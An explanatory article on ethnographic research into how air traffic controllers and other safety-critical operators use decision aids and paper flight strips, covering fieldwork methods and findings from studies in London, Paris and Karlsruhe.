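# Ethnographic studies of how operators use automated decision aids in safety-critical work

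## What these studies examine and why use departs from design

Air traffic controllers, nurses, radiologists and nuclear plant operators work with software that issues warnings, makes predictions or recommends actions, and they are accountable for the outcome even when the software is wrong. Since the 1980s, sociologists, anthropologists and safety researchers have observed this work in control rooms and hospital wards. They have repeatedly found people using the tools in ways the designers did not plan. Some of these departures keep the work going and others are dangerous, and it is hard to tell them apart without detailed knowledge of the job.

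A decision aid is software that warns, predicts, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. The operator is the person who works with the aid and answers for the result, such as a nurse or a plant controller. Ethnography is research in which someone observes people in their own setting over a long period and talks with them about what they are doing. Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues (1994), in *Cooperative Systems Design*, explain that the observation has to be prolonged because a working group depends on tacit knowledge that a casual visitor will not notice. They also say that the ethnographer arrives without a list of questions and, in principle, tries not to judge what people do. A workplace study is an ethnography, often using video, of how people coordinate work through talk, tools and the room around them.

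An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude on its own, but a decision aid, such as a warning on an air traffic controller's screen, does not affect the aircraft until the controller speaks to a pilot. Some designs fall in between. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues describe a mode in which the software starts an action, notifies the controller and lets the controller veto it. The controller still formally decides, but only whether to interrupt an action already under way, and a controller who is busy with something else agrees by default.

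### One control position

Procter and Rouncefield, in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), describe air traffic control as the "safe, orderly and efficient management of planes through controlled airspace". En-route control covers the part of a flight between take-off and landing. Authorities divide the airspace into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team, and a flight passes from one sector to the next. UK controllers work in "watches", groups of about 15 who regularly share shifts in the same centre, according to a fieldworker's account in Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026). Each sector has a tactical controller, who speaks to the pilots by radio, and a planning controller, who agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will enter and leave. In the early 1990s, when Sommerville and colleagues described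 the UK system, a sector had a team of five, and two such teams shared a bank of screens and telephones called a control suite.

The radar gives controllers a flat, real-time picture of where aircraft are, with sector boundaries, coastlines and airports drawn in. It does not show where the aircraft will be in a few minutes, which is what most of the job is about. For that, controllers use flight strips. Each strip, on paper or on a screen, gives one flight's plan: its identity, origin, destination, heading, current and requested height, and the time it should pass over a given radio beacon. In the system that Sommerville and colleagues describe, a printer produced the strip 40 minutes before the aircraft entered the sector. Controllers put it in a rack, ordered by the points the flights would pass over, and wrote on it every instruction they gave.

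A flight might cross a sector in as little as ten minutes, so several suites held strips for the same aircraft at once. What a controller wrote on one copy did not appear on the others. If a change affected the height or heading at which the aircraft would leave the sector, somebody had to pass it on by phone.

In American centres, computers did more of the preparation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes two processors. One takes in the flight plan, works out the flying time and the points along the route, assigns a preferred route if necessary, and sends strips to printers at every facility that will handle the flight. The other turns radar returns into labels giving each aircraft's identity, height and speed. Only the radar processor had a backup, and the council reports that losing the flight plans usually disrupted the system more than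 losing the radar did.

Separation is the minimum distance or time that controllers must keep between aircraft. If two flights are due over the same beacon at the same height and nearly the same time, a planning controller can see this from the strips well before the radar picture looks alarming, and may ask the neighbouring sector to send one of them in higher. Otherwise, the tactical controller tells one pilot to climb or turn and writes the instruction on the strip. In a handover, one sector passes responsibility for an aircraft to the next at the boundary between them. US controllers could make handovers through the radar computer by the time of the National Research Council report.

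Conflict detection tools predict when two aircraft will lose separation. The simplest ones project both tracks forward and raise a warning if the gap becomes too small. A program that uses only radar tracks has no record of a turn the controller has already decided on, so it may warn of a problem the controller has dealt with. Sommerville and colleagues thought a live flight database, with controllers' instructions recorded as they gave them, could support automated conflict warnings and let more aircraft into the same airspace. Recording the instructions then becomes part of the controller's work, and the quality of the warnings depends on it.

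### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is the job as procedures and designers describe it, while work as done is the job as operators carry it out. The wording is fairly recent, but the idea is French. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces it to a research centre where the neuropsychologist Ombredane and the statistician Faverge were examining the aptitude tests used to select adults for training courses. They found that the tests did not match the real tasks. Their 1955 book, *L'analyse du travail*, therefore separated what workers do (the requirements of the task) from how they do it (the sequences by which they actually meet those requirements). Requirements change during the work, and workers follow the changes by picking out cues, which the analyst has to find. Sommerville and colleagues saw one such cue among controllers,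 who looked across at the strips of adjacent sectors to judge how busy they themselves were about to be.

French ergonomists came to contrast "prescribed work" with "real work", and for a long time they treated the prescription as something in the organisers' heads. Daniellou notes a later correction, fully developed only around 2000, that prescribed work is part of real work because the procedure is one of the things an operator has to deal with. A nurse who fills in a form at the end of a shift because an auditor will read it is doing real work, even if the form describes the shift badly.

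Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel presented the distinction in its current form to aviation readers in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017), where he stresses the distance between the people who imagine work and the people who do it. People who plan their own morning notice when the plan fails and change it. A designer or manager who plans someone else's work, months ahead and in another building, doesn't notice and adjust in this way. The planner also has little time, works from incomplete and partly outdated information, and has to imagine the conditions under which the work will take place. Hollnagel includes equipment design in this kind of imagining. Designers of a decision aid make assumptions about who will look at it, when, and what else those people will have in front of them. These assumptions are hard to revise once the tool is in the control room.

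Hollnagel makes a theoretical argument that nobody can prescribe work precisely, in practice or in principle. The article allows that very regular industries such as chip production can come close, at considerable cost, but holds that aviation cannot. This doesn't mean that operators are right whenever they depart from a procedure. Hollnagel says only that the gap between prescribed and actual work "may or may not be problematic", and recommends that managers find out what shapes the work and keep its variability within acceptable limits. The article doesn't explain how to set those limits.

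### Plans, and the ironies of automation

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave a reason to doubt that designers could close the gap by imagining the work more carefully and writing better procedures. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a Xerox research report that became a book in 1987, disputed the view, then common in artificial intelligence research, that people act by carrying out plans they hold in their heads. Suchman argued that people use plans as resources when they consider what to do or explain what they did, but that plans do not determine action because they cannot specify every circumstance in advance. The report compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can look at it. Suchman videotaped people, some of them eminent computer scientists, trying to make copies on a large photocopier with an experimental help system based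 on the planning view. The system could register only actions that changed the state of the machine, so it could not detect what else users did or said to each other as they tried to make sense of the instructions. Years later, in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman fairly described the study as "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" into how people follow instructions. It provides good evidence about the limits of plans, but rather indirect evidence about skilled operators doing a job they know.

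Writing about industrial process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who think the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and people are poorly placed to do either. Manual skill fades without use, and a takeover tends to come when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need alarms to detect faults, and someone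 has to notice when an alarm is broken. A worse irony is that engineers ask operators to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. All this applies most directly to automation that runs the process. An operator with a decision aid still makes decisions and so keeps some practice, but Bainbridge expected problems there too, because people react more slowly when following advice than when they generate the sequence of actions themselves. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. The paper is five pages long and has no fieldwork of its own, so others had to find out how far operators in real control rooms ran into these problems and what they did about them.

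### Why researchers began to watch

Before ethnographers became involved, designers usually studied work through task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and records who performs each one and by what rule. Sommerville and colleagues objected that this method treated a task as something an individual does and took for granted the setting that gave the task its purpose. Software engineering notations made this worse, because none made explicit provision for cooperation and analysts tended to leave out whatever a notation could not express. Asking users helped only partly, since a controller knows the details of one job, has personal shortcuts, and may never have had reason to think about how the whole team works together.

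Several experimental systems that came out of this approach put the controllers' strips on a computer to capture each instruction automatically, and the controllers were mostly unhappy with them. Sommerville and colleagues quote Hopkin's observation that nearly all the automation offered to controllers was for one person at one screen, although teams had previously done many of the same functions. They drew on the phrase "working division of labour" to describe what the designers had missed, which is that a team shares out its tasks as the traffic requires and keeps renegotiating the arrangement, whatever the job descriptions say. The diagnosis is plausible, though they offer it as a belief and give no count of systems or controllers. An interface can also fail because it is slow or badly laid out. Researchers had to watch the team at work in the control room to find out which explanation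 was right.

### Three research traditions

The researchers who observed operators at work came from different disciplines, and they notice different things when, for example, an air traffic controller sees a conflict alert and does nothing.

Sociologists doing workplace studies would want to see the minute or so around the alert, on video if possible. They would look for details such as whether the planning controller leaned over and pointed at a strip, or whether the tactical controller had already spoken to one of the pilots. This tradition owes much to ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology Suchman drew on, which studies how people make their actions intelligible to one another. It includes the Lancaster and Paris studies of flight strips and the current UK fieldwork in *Trustworthy AI* (2025). For the UK work, researchers have observed two operations rooms and trainees' simulator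 sessions to learn what being a competent controller involves in everyday practice. Its interest in trust is typical of workplace studies, whose researchers doubt that an operator simply trusts a tool or doesn't. The organisers of a workshop at ECSCW (2026), a European conference on computer-supported cooperative work, say that trust "has contours".

Cognitive systems engineering began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor and the safety theories of the day could not explain why. Hollnagel and David Woods named the field in 1983. They proposed studying people and machines together as one "joint cognitive system" and asking how well that system copes when something unexpected happens. For the ignored alert, a researcher in this tradition would look at what data the software had, what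 the controller could see of its workings, and whether the two together would have caught a real conflict. Researchers also do much of this work on site, but they look for patterns that carry over from one industry to another, and they generally want to design something at the end.

An organisational sociologist would start with the organisation and its history. Perhaps the centre has had frequent false alerts for years, or its managers track delays more carefully than warnings, or controllers learned in training which alerts their seniors ignore. Diane Vaughan, who had reconstructed how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, studied US air traffic control between 1998 and 2003 and published the results in 2021. Such research relies on documents and institutional history as well as observation, because what a controller does at the screen depends partly on decisions other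 people made long before the shift began.

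## Setting up the fieldwork and recording what operators do

### The question and the site

Researchers often start with someone else's question, which may assume something the fieldwork should test. *Is Paper Safer?* describes Mackay's study of Paris controllers in the 1990s, sponsored by the French research centre for air navigation. The opening question was how to help controllers move from paper flight strips to "more modern" computer systems, which assumes that they should move. Mackay began by asking people around the organisation how they saw the controllers' work and the strips. Engineers told her that strips mattered for the information printed on them, and many took the controllers' objections to typing in data as resistance to change. Controllers who had tried the new systems found them slower and possibly more dangerous. To find out who was right, she needed to ask the plainer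 question of what controllers do with the strips and when. For a warning tool, the equivalent is to ask who sees the warning, what they have already done by then, and what they do next.

Randall and Rouncefield (2006), in *Fieldwork for Design*, distinguish "innocent" fieldwork, which ignores the designers' concerns at first, from "informed" fieldwork, which follows them. They prefer to start with innocent fieldwork, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the work will matter, and to take up the designers' questions later. The London air traffic study of the early 1990s followed this order. The fieldworker spent about four weeks in the control centre, the designers questioned him at length, and he went back with their questions. They did about four rounds of this. In Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), Diane Vaughan recalls starting her American study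 with only an article or two in mind. She asked what made the system so safe ("or is it?") and what controllers do that technology can't replace.

The choice of site depends on whether the researcher wants to know one group well or to find out what varies between groups. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) explains that she picked four New England facilities because they covered the four kinds of work controllers do: a large airport tower, a small one, a radar room for middle altitudes and a centre for high altitudes. They also passed aircraft to one another, so she could study them as a small version of the whole system. Mackay first spent four months with a single team at the Athis Mons centre near Paris. She then visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands, for between a few hours and two days each, to see which of the Paris team's habits were local.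 A day is long enough to notice that controllers in Bordeaux lay their strips on a stepped table without holders, but not to see how they cope on a bad day.

Control rooms are unusually convenient for ethnographic fieldwork because one observer can see most of the work from a single seat. In a hospital, work with a decision aid may be spread across a ward, a laboratory and several telephones, so a lone observer has to choose which to follow.

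### Access and protection

Permission from the head of a control centre lets a researcher in but does not secure everyone else's cooperation. Randall and Rouncefield point out that secretaries and shop-floor staff can block a study as well as managers can. When Hughes, King and colleagues tried to study software engineers, the company cancelled one of the projects they were following, and they had trouble getting onto another because a manager whose team was under heavy pressure did not much want a fieldworker there (*Moving Out from the Control Room*, 1994). Other insiders are too helpful and insist on deciding what the observer should look at. Randall and Rouncefield advise going along with them to keep their goodwill, even if it wastes some time. What these insiders choose to show is worth writing down because it indicates how they would like the work to look.

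Where operators are unionised, their union's agreement matters as much as management's. French controllers who received a keyboard for entering flight plan changes in 1965 demanded and got a bonus for using it. A study of a new tool can therefore be closely tied to pay negotiations, and a union that first hears from a manager that operators will be filmed has good reason to refuse. The safest course is to give union and management the same written account of the study before the first visit, including who is paying for it. Randall and Rouncefield warn fieldworkers not to alarm people by suggesting that the results might cost them their jobs. This is sound advice about tact, but if the employer does hope to cut staff with the tool, operators should know that before they agree to help. Hughes and colleagues concede that it is harder for a fieldworker to behave like a guest in applied projects,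 since much information technology is meant to reorganise work and often to displace labour.

Operators who trust an observer will break rules while being watched. Mackay found that controllers did so constantly, because they were under pressure both to move more traffic and to have no accidents. One told her that following the official rules exactly would cut traffic by half or more. A description of the work that left this out would be false, but including it can get someone disciplined, and removing names gives little protection in a small group. Mackay's article identifies the team, which had 15 members, and lists sample video clips by sector, date and time to the second. Anyone with the duty roster could probably work out who was at the position. The clips only show people pointing at strips, so no harm is likely, but a similar list of ignored warnings could easily be used as evidence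 against operators.

A researcher can keep dates and sectors vague in print, combine details from several people, let operators stop the camera, and keep the raw recordings away from the employer. Everyone should agree beforehand on what happens if the camera records a near miss or the observer sees a danger that nobody else has noticed. Controllers know that they can go to jail after an accident, as Mackay points out, and researchers shouldn't promise secrecy that a court could overturn.

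### Learning enough to follow the work

*Fieldwork for Design* recommends that fieldworkers take the role of a novice, who can ask naive questions about things that experienced people no longer notice. They have to earn that role by working the same shifts and putting up with the same conditions as everyone else. Dave Randall admits in the book that he was several months into the London study before someone told him the clock in the operations room looked "wrong" because air traffic control runs on Greenwich Mean Time.

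Controllers in Paris took about three years to qualify, and Mackay told the team that she and her colleagues weren't trying to become controllers. They needed to learn enough to read a strip, match a radio call to the right aircraft, and recognise when something was unusual. For four months they followed the team's schedule, including nights and weekends. It helped that students worked at nearly every position and that senior controllers questioned them or explained things after each session. The senior controllers treated the researchers as very junior controllers. Mackay found the senior controllers far more articulate about their work than people she had studied in other professions, which she attributes to their constant teaching. Fieldworkers in a trade with few apprentices will probably need more time.

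Without this background, an observer can easily misread what operators are doing. A visiting American pilot saw controllers chatting beside the working positions and remarked on how relaxed their life was. Mackay had been there long enough to know that they were also following the traffic. A controller talking to her would stop mid-sentence, deal with a phone call or a problem nearby, and finish the sentence a minute to half an hour later.

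Early questions help a fieldworker get oriented, but the answers shouldn't carry much weight. People answer the question they think they heard and leave out whatever they assume the questioner doesn't care about. Randall and Rouncefield suggest waiting to ask serious questions until the fieldworker knows enough to tell which are relevant. In a control room, the fieldworker also has to wait for a quiet moment. Shadowing avoids part of the problem. Vaughan observed while plugged in with working controllers, so she didn't have to rely on their memory of an exchange. Interviews are better for learning what can't be observed, such as why a controller distrusts a particular alert.

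### Notes, video and logs

A page of field notes from London, reproduced by Randall and Rouncefield, shows what handwritten notes can record. At 8.50 a chief controller tells a colleague on the phone that a flight is climbing well and could be at 27,000 feet by a certain point. He gets agreement to that height and to 35,000 feet later, and tells the controller beside him, who writes 270 on the strip, that it is approved. A computer log might contain only the writing of that number. In another entry, someone brings over a handwritten message telephoned from Scottish Control, and the fieldworker adds in brackets that Scottish would normally have rung the assistant directly. Without that remark, the event would seem trivial rather than a sign that something was unusual.

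One weakness of the notes is that the fieldworker has already decided what to leave out. Sommerville and colleagues also found that only the ethnographer who had done the observing could interpret them. It helps to separate on the page what happened, what people said was normal, and how the observer interpreted it, so that someone else can later disagree with the interpretation without discarding the record of what happened.

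Video records events that happen too quickly to write down or that overlap, such as two controllers writing on different strips at the same moment. Mackay and her colleagues spent the first six weeks without a camera, dividing their time between informal conversation and focused observation, so that when filming began they knew what they wanted to film and the controllers were used to them. They then taped sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. They concentrated on the busiest days (Monday, Thursday and Friday) and the busiest hours, but included slow periods, at least one session on every weekday, and some weekend work. The sessions covered stormy and sunny weather, strike days and normal days, and traffic from calm to very stressful.

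The team filmed mostly from a fixed tripod, which makes it easy to count actions but misses everything outside the frame. They therefore took notes on what happened off camera, including near misses, power failures and misunderstandings with pilots. They also periodically counted the strips and controllers at every position in the room, so that they could later tell whether a taped position was busy because the whole centre was. They made timed notes on over 100 hours of work, almost 50 of which they also filmed. The timetable of taped sessions runs from 4.30 in the morning to 7.30 in the evening, so the night work is in the notes but apparently not on tape.

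For three of the sessions, Mackay also copied every strip the controllers had written on and compared the marks with the video. A modern decision aid's log can serve the same purpose. It can record when each warning appeared, how long it stayed on the screen and which button the operator pressed, and it covers months of shifts that nobody observed. But if a controller dismisses a warning after two seconds, the log won't show whether he had already told the pilot to turn or hadn't read the warning. Logs are most useful for choosing which shifts to attend and for checking afterwards whether those shifts were typical. They often identify individuals by login, so the agreement with the operators has to cover the logs too.

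### Coding and checking the interpretation

Coding means labelling each instance of something in the material, so that the researcher can compare instances instead of relying on the most memorable one. Mackay used her notes and the video to choose ten sessions for detailed coding. She also edited together clips of similar actions and indexed them by tape, sector, time and a short label, such as "2 hands" for two controllers pointing at strips at once. She reports no test of whether a second person would have labelled the sessions in the same way. The coding is good evidence that a practice exists and of what it looks like, but it can't give a reliable figure for how often the team did it.

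When an operator departs from a procedure, the record should include the rule, what the person did, and what else was going on at the time. Randall and Rouncefield describe cashiers at a building society, a kind of British savings and mortgage bank, who were supposed to enter a new account's details while the customer waited, so that the customer could check and sign them. One cashier was serving a man who wanted to open four accounts while the queue stretched out of the door, so she opened the accounts and put off entering the details. An observer who recorded only "procedure not followed" would leave out the queue, which explains what she did. Randall and Rouncefield say never to assume that workers skip a procedure because they can't be bothered. Sometimes that is the reason, and a note that there was no queue would help to show it.

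Mackay showed the edited clips to the controllers and asked what they thought of her interpretations. She also returned to the control room after the four months, when the analysis had raised new questions. Showing operators clips is a better check than sending them a draft report, because they can point to a hand movement on the screen and say that the researcher has misunderstood it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than their objections, since people may agree out of politeness or because the interpretation flatters them.

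The current UK study has a less extensive design. Besides observing the two operations rooms and the simulator sessions, the researchers held discussions averaging 60 minutes with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college, according to *Trustworthy AI*. They recorded and transcribed the discussions and analysed them for themes. Procter and Rouncefield say the discussions were partly a way to check the observers' understanding. Both papers are short, neither gives the hours of observation, and a full account is still in preparation.

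The interviews are enough to establish that controllers recognise particular weaknesses in their tools and can explain how they learned about them, but not how often controllers ignore a warning or how often they are right to. When one controller says that 90% of what a tool does is "spot on", the figure is evidence of that controller's opinion, and somebody would have to go through the logs to measure the tool's accuracy. Mackay's design is much better for studying what people did with their hands and voices over a minute. But a controller who reads a warning, decides it is spurious and carries on may do nothing that a camera could record, and interviews are better for studying that decision. A study of trust in an alert could use both methods, by playing the controller a clip and asking what he or she made of the alert.

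### Long and short studies

Hughes and colleagues use "quick and dirty" to describe a brief study that gives designers a general but informed sense of a workplace without attempting a complete account. They admit that the idea partly rationalises their project with the software engineers, which went wrong. They had planned to repeat the London pattern of long fieldwork and successive prototypes, but the work was too spread out for one fieldworker to cover. They still learned enough to see that the tool they intended to build was wrongly conceived, because it would have worked only if project teams used it consistently.

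Short studies can be very good at showing that an assumption about the work is wrong. In another case that Randall and Rouncefield describe, a computer company considering buying a model of how building society branches work paid for about three weeks of fieldwork in two branches to check it. The fieldwork showed that the model almost entirely ignored what happens at the front desk, and the company decided not to buy it. Similarly, if a design assumes that nurses read a risk score at the bedside, but for a week they all read it in the corridor afterwards, further months of observation are unlikely to resolve the problem. Supporting a claim that a way of working is safe takes far more observation, because the claim covers the days when things go wrong.

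The London study lasted six months and followed an earlier one, which brought the total to well over a year, and Randall and Rouncefield still couldn't say that it was complete. Their rule of thumb is to stop when the fieldworker is learning little that is new. They add that this applies only to ordinary situations, and that fieldworkers should also list what they haven't seen. Duration alone is a poor guide to quality. *Development and application of a qualitative rapid analysis framework*, a paper on research in primary care, finds no agreement on what counts as "rapid", and suggestions range from a few days to six months. Mackay's four months with the Paris team would count as rapid by the upper figure. A reader learns more from the number of hours observed, which shifts they fell on and how busy those shifts were.

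### How studies go wrong

Mackay visited the control centre at Maastricht because people said it had got rid of paper strips. Her host, who was not a controller, told her that the controllers had switched to electronic ones. Over two days, she saw every controller ignore the electronic strips except one student, who was taking his qualification test. At the Amsterdam approach centre, another host told her that controllers "never write on strips anymore" and gave her about 50 used strips, 80% of which had writing on them. A researcher who had only interviewed the hosts would have reported that both centres had successfully switched to electronic working. A claim about what operators always or never do is a warning sign when it comes from someone who doesn't do the job. Researchers can often find out whether it is true with little effort, by looking at used strips or a week of logs.

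The student at Maastricht presumably used the electronic strips because an examiner was present, and operators may perform for a researcher in the same way. At the centre run by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, controllers behaved visibly differently when a supervisor was there. Mackay noticed this nowhere else, though subtler changes are harder to spot. Signs of this include operators working more by the book in the observer's first week than in the fourth, and logs that look different on shifts without an observer. Staying longer should help, since someone handling 20 aircraft has little attention to spare for an audience. The Paris controllers were also used to being watched by students. These are reasons to think the effect was small in Mackay's study, but she didn't measure it.

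The timing of visits can also mislead. Mackay saw the tower at Orly airport only in a low-stress period, so her observations there are little help in understanding how controllers handle a rush. Most of the London fieldwork took place in winter, and the controllers kept mentioning how busy it got in summer, so the researchers realized they had to come back. During the Paris study, building work in the control room made it noisier than usual and caused more power failures, so a count of equipment failures would have been too high.

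An observer will almost certainly miss the rarest events. Vaughan finished her first period of fieldwork in June 2001. On 11 September, three of her four facilities handled the aircraft that hijackers flew into the World Trade Center, and she had to rely on other people's accounts to reconstruct what the controllers did that morning. She went back in 2002, and again in 2017 after the system had been automated. The London fieldworker never saw a disaster, but he saw some "air misses" that he could compare with the controllers' stories about worse days. The failure that matters most in a decision aid may happen only once in several years. Researchers have to study it through incident reports, or in a simulator where instructors can stage it, and should say that they never saw it happen in actual operations.

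The last common mistake is to generalize about "controllers" from fifteen people in one room. Mackay met a controller who was upset because someone from another team had objected to his writing "W" on a strip as a warning. Paris controllers avoided solving problems by changing an aircraft's height, while controllers at Reims admired that approach. The UK controllers in *Trustworthy AI* also say that different watches use the same equipment differently. Researchers should therefore have evidence from at least two teams before they apply a finding about how operators treat an alert to a whole centre.

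### What would count against an ethnographic claim

Whether an ethnographer's claim can be refuted, which sceptical engineers sometimes doubt, depends on what the claim is. If the claim is only that a practice exists, one clear recording supports it, and a critic has to show that the recording means something else. The people in the recording, or a second observer who knows the work, may be able to do that. If the claim is that the practice is usual, sessions, shifts or teams without it count against the claim, and the researcher should have looked for them.

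Claims about what a practice is for are harder to test. Mackay argues that handling paper strips helps controllers remember the traffic and so contributes to safety. Watching controllers handle strips can't show that they would remember less without doing so. The best evidence against her claim would be a busy, complicated sector where controllers had worked just as safely for a long time without strips and had invented no substitute. Maastricht doesn't qualify, because only its simplest sectors had dropped paper strips, and every controller there kept a pad for handwritten notes.

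Mackay's article cites a 1995 study by Bressolle and colleagues as having demonstrated that controllers write more on their strips as traffic increases. Mackay, however, observed that they write most in medium traffic and as little as possible when traffic becomes complex. Both could be right if writing rises with traffic up to a point and then falls, or if the teams had different habits. Researchers could settle this by collecting used strips and traffic figures from a few dozen sessions across several teams and counting the marks per aircraft at each level of traffic.

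## Finding out what the present tools do before replacing them

Engineers who valued paper flight strips mainly for their printed data designed replacements that showed the same data on a screen. Mackay reports that they saw no functional difference between picking a value from a menu with a mouse and writing it on paper. Researchers can find out whether the engineers were right by following the strips through a shift and noting every use that a list of printed data would leave out. They have to do this before the strips are replaced, because afterwards there may be nobody left working with them.

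### Reading one strip

A used paper flight strip is an easy place to start. Mackay reproduces one for Air France flight 540, printed on 4 October 1997 for a Paris sector called UX.

The section on the far left gives the flight number (AFR 540), the aircraft's radar identification number (4332), its type (a Boeing 737), its speed (450), and its destination and departure airports. The destination is LFPO, Paris Orly. The departure airport is LFBO, which Mackay gives as Bordeaux, though it is the code for Toulouse. The pilot has requested flight level 310, or 31,000 feet, and the same number in angle brackets in the next section shows that the request was granted. The next entry is TW, for Terminal West, the sector that will receive the aircraft next. The following two sections are for the aircraft's height while it is in the UX sector. The route comes after them as a row of beacons with times: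 BALAN at 13:13, AMB at 13:20, CDN at 13:26 and EPR at 13:31. These times are estimates, and none of the printed information records what the aircraft actually did.

The rest is handwriting. The controller has circled LFPO so that anyone glancing down the column can pick out the aircraft that will soon descend towards Orly. A slash from the approved level to TW means that the controller has authorised that level and the pilot has agreed. In the height sections, the controller has replaced 310 with 250 and drawn a downward arrow as a reminder that the aircraft is descending. Controllers underline each new level when the pilot agrees to it, and the underlining is the legal record of the agreement. A V over EPR means that the pilot may fly there directly from BALAN, skipping the two beacons in between. Pilots often ask for direct routes to save time, but these routes make a collision more likely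 because routes cross and carry traffic in both directions.

Anyone planning a decision aid should study these marks. A program with only the printed plan would place this flight over AMB at 13:20, at 31,000 feet, when it actually has permission to bypass AMB and is descending to 25,000. The engineers therefore reasonably wanted controllers to enter such changes in the computer. But the circle and the arrow add no data, because the destination is already printed and the two heights show that the aircraft is descending. The controller drew them to make something easy to see or hard to forget, and a system that recorded every instruction could still fail to do that.

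A researcher needs to examine more than one strip, because controllers mark them differently. Some Paris controllers marked a direct route with a V, others with a circle or with a line and a loop. Students wrote the most, partly to show that they knew the rules. A few senior controllers wrote very little, mostly in a hurry just before a new team arrived, which suggests that they were writing for their successors rather than themselves. Even a large collection of strips doesn't show where each one lay on the board, who moved it there, or who noticed, because it preserves only the writing.

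### The strip as a shared record in London

In the late 1980s, a group at Lancaster University began to study those other uses at the control centre near London. According to Martin (2011), in *Control Rooms*, Dave Randall and Richard Harper did the fieldwork alongside sociologists and computer scientists led by John Hughes and Ian Sommerville. *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, a short summary of the study, describes the five people at a control suite as two controllers, two assistants and a sector chief.

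Some controllers told the researchers that "working the strips" was the essence of the job. Sommerville and colleagues describe three uses for the strips. First, putting them in the rack and reordering them while making decisions reminds each controller what is on them, which helps the controller keep a mental picture of the airspace. Second, the strips help with planning, since 40 minutes' notice lets a controller work out a strategy in advance. Third, they are a shared record for the team, since anyone at the suite can look at the board and see the current traffic and the decisions behind it.

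These uses don't all carry over to other centres. In Karlsruhe, where Potthast did the 2001 fieldwork described in *Ethnography of a Paper Strip* (2008), strips came out about 20 minutes ahead, compared with only several minutes in Paris. A Paris strip can't have been much help in planning half an hour ahead, so a designer who took the London list to Paris would be trying to preserve a use that the strips there didn't have.

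The Lancaster researchers found that people in different jobs wrote on the strips in different colours. Each amendment therefore showed who had made it, so a colleague with a doubt knew whom to ask. A screen that displays every new height in the same typeface omits this information unless someone remembers to add it back.

A controller who saw a problem coming would push the strip out of line with the others in the rack. They called this "cocking out" a strip. It took about a second and warned the whole team without anyone having to speak. Paris controllers slid strips to the left or right in their holders for the same purpose. At Karlsruhe, a controller might leave a strip slightly over the edge of the rack to signal a possible conflict while a colleague was busy with something else. Three centres in different countries did much the same thing, which is fairly good evidence that it meets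 a real need. Designers usually want an automated conflict alert to do the same job, but a cocked-out strip comes from a colleague who has already looked at the traffic and decided that this pair of aircraft is worth worrying about.

Assistants caught errors while loading the printed strips into their holders, presumably because it is difficult to handle every strip without reading some of them. This check was in nobody's job description. The assistants' job could look purely clerical, and a task analysis would list the loading as a step to automate. Sending the flight data straight to the controller's screen would then save an assistant's time but also remove the check.

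The "working division of labour" also relied on the board, because colleagues could see from it how someone was coping and take over part of the load. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000) note in *Technology and social interaction*, their review of workplace studies, that responsibility for an aircraft sometimes passed from one person to another without a word. If nobody says who has the aircraft, two people might each believe that the other has it. Whether this is safe depends on how people in the room know who is responsible, and the best description of that comes from Paris.

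### Handling strips in Paris

Mackay paid particular attention to how controllers handled the strips. When a new strip came off the printer, someone had to pick it up, fit it into a holder and find a place for it among the others. She argues that this handling makes the controller register the new flight. She uses the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordances" for what an object lets a person do with it, and a strip has many. Controllers kept one in the hand as a reminder to deal with it next. They put the strips of two conflicting aircraft side by side, or directly across from each other in neighbouring columns. Before splitting a group of sectors between two positions, they sorted the strips into two columns.

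Most controllers who took over a position touched every strip and moved a few. Potthast saw the same thing at Karlsruhe, where controllers handed over after 90 minutes and the new controller quickly ran a finger over the strips one by one. In Paris, the new controller rarely needed more than a minute before giving instructions to pilots, and the previous controller stayed nearby for about five minutes in case of trouble. Mackay thinks that rearranging the strips matters more than the resulting layout. If she is right, a screen that sorts the strips automatically could reproduce the layout exactly and still lose most of the benefit.

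Picking up a strip also settled who was responsible for the aircraft. When a position became too busy and controllers split its sectors, they carried the strips to the new position, and everyone present recognised whoever had picked up a strip as the person in charge of that flight. In airport towers, controllers passed a strip from one position to the next as the aircraft taxied and took off, sometimes by throwing it. Handling strips this way let them work with so little talk. Two controllers could write on different strips on the same board at the same moment, each intending to check what the other had written, without any doubt about who had which aircraft. The prototypes that Mackay looked at made responsibility clear by giving controllers more separate roles, which also gave them less opportunity to check each other.

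Controllers showed how urgent a flight was by where they put its strip. The planning controller sits beside the radar controller, as the tactical controller is called in Paris. She can hear his radio calls, see what he is pointing at, and judge how much he can take in. If a new flight doesn't concern him yet, she keeps the strip on her side, outside his field of view. If he should deal with it soon, she moves it to where he will see it from the corner of his eye. If it is urgent, she leans into his space and puts it on top of his board, which tells him it can't wait. He can still ignore it until he can stop what he is doing, and he can look across for new strips before she offers them. A pop-up warning on a screen appears in the same place and with the same force whether the radar controller is idle or in the middle of giving a pilot an instruction.

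Even when traffic became too complex for much writing, the Paris controllers kept touching the strips, moving their hands systematically over the board. The drop in writing is a problem for any decision aid that depends on controllers recording their instructions. The aid needs the most input in complex traffic, when a good warning would be most valuable, but its information about the traffic is likely to be worst then because controllers are recording so little.

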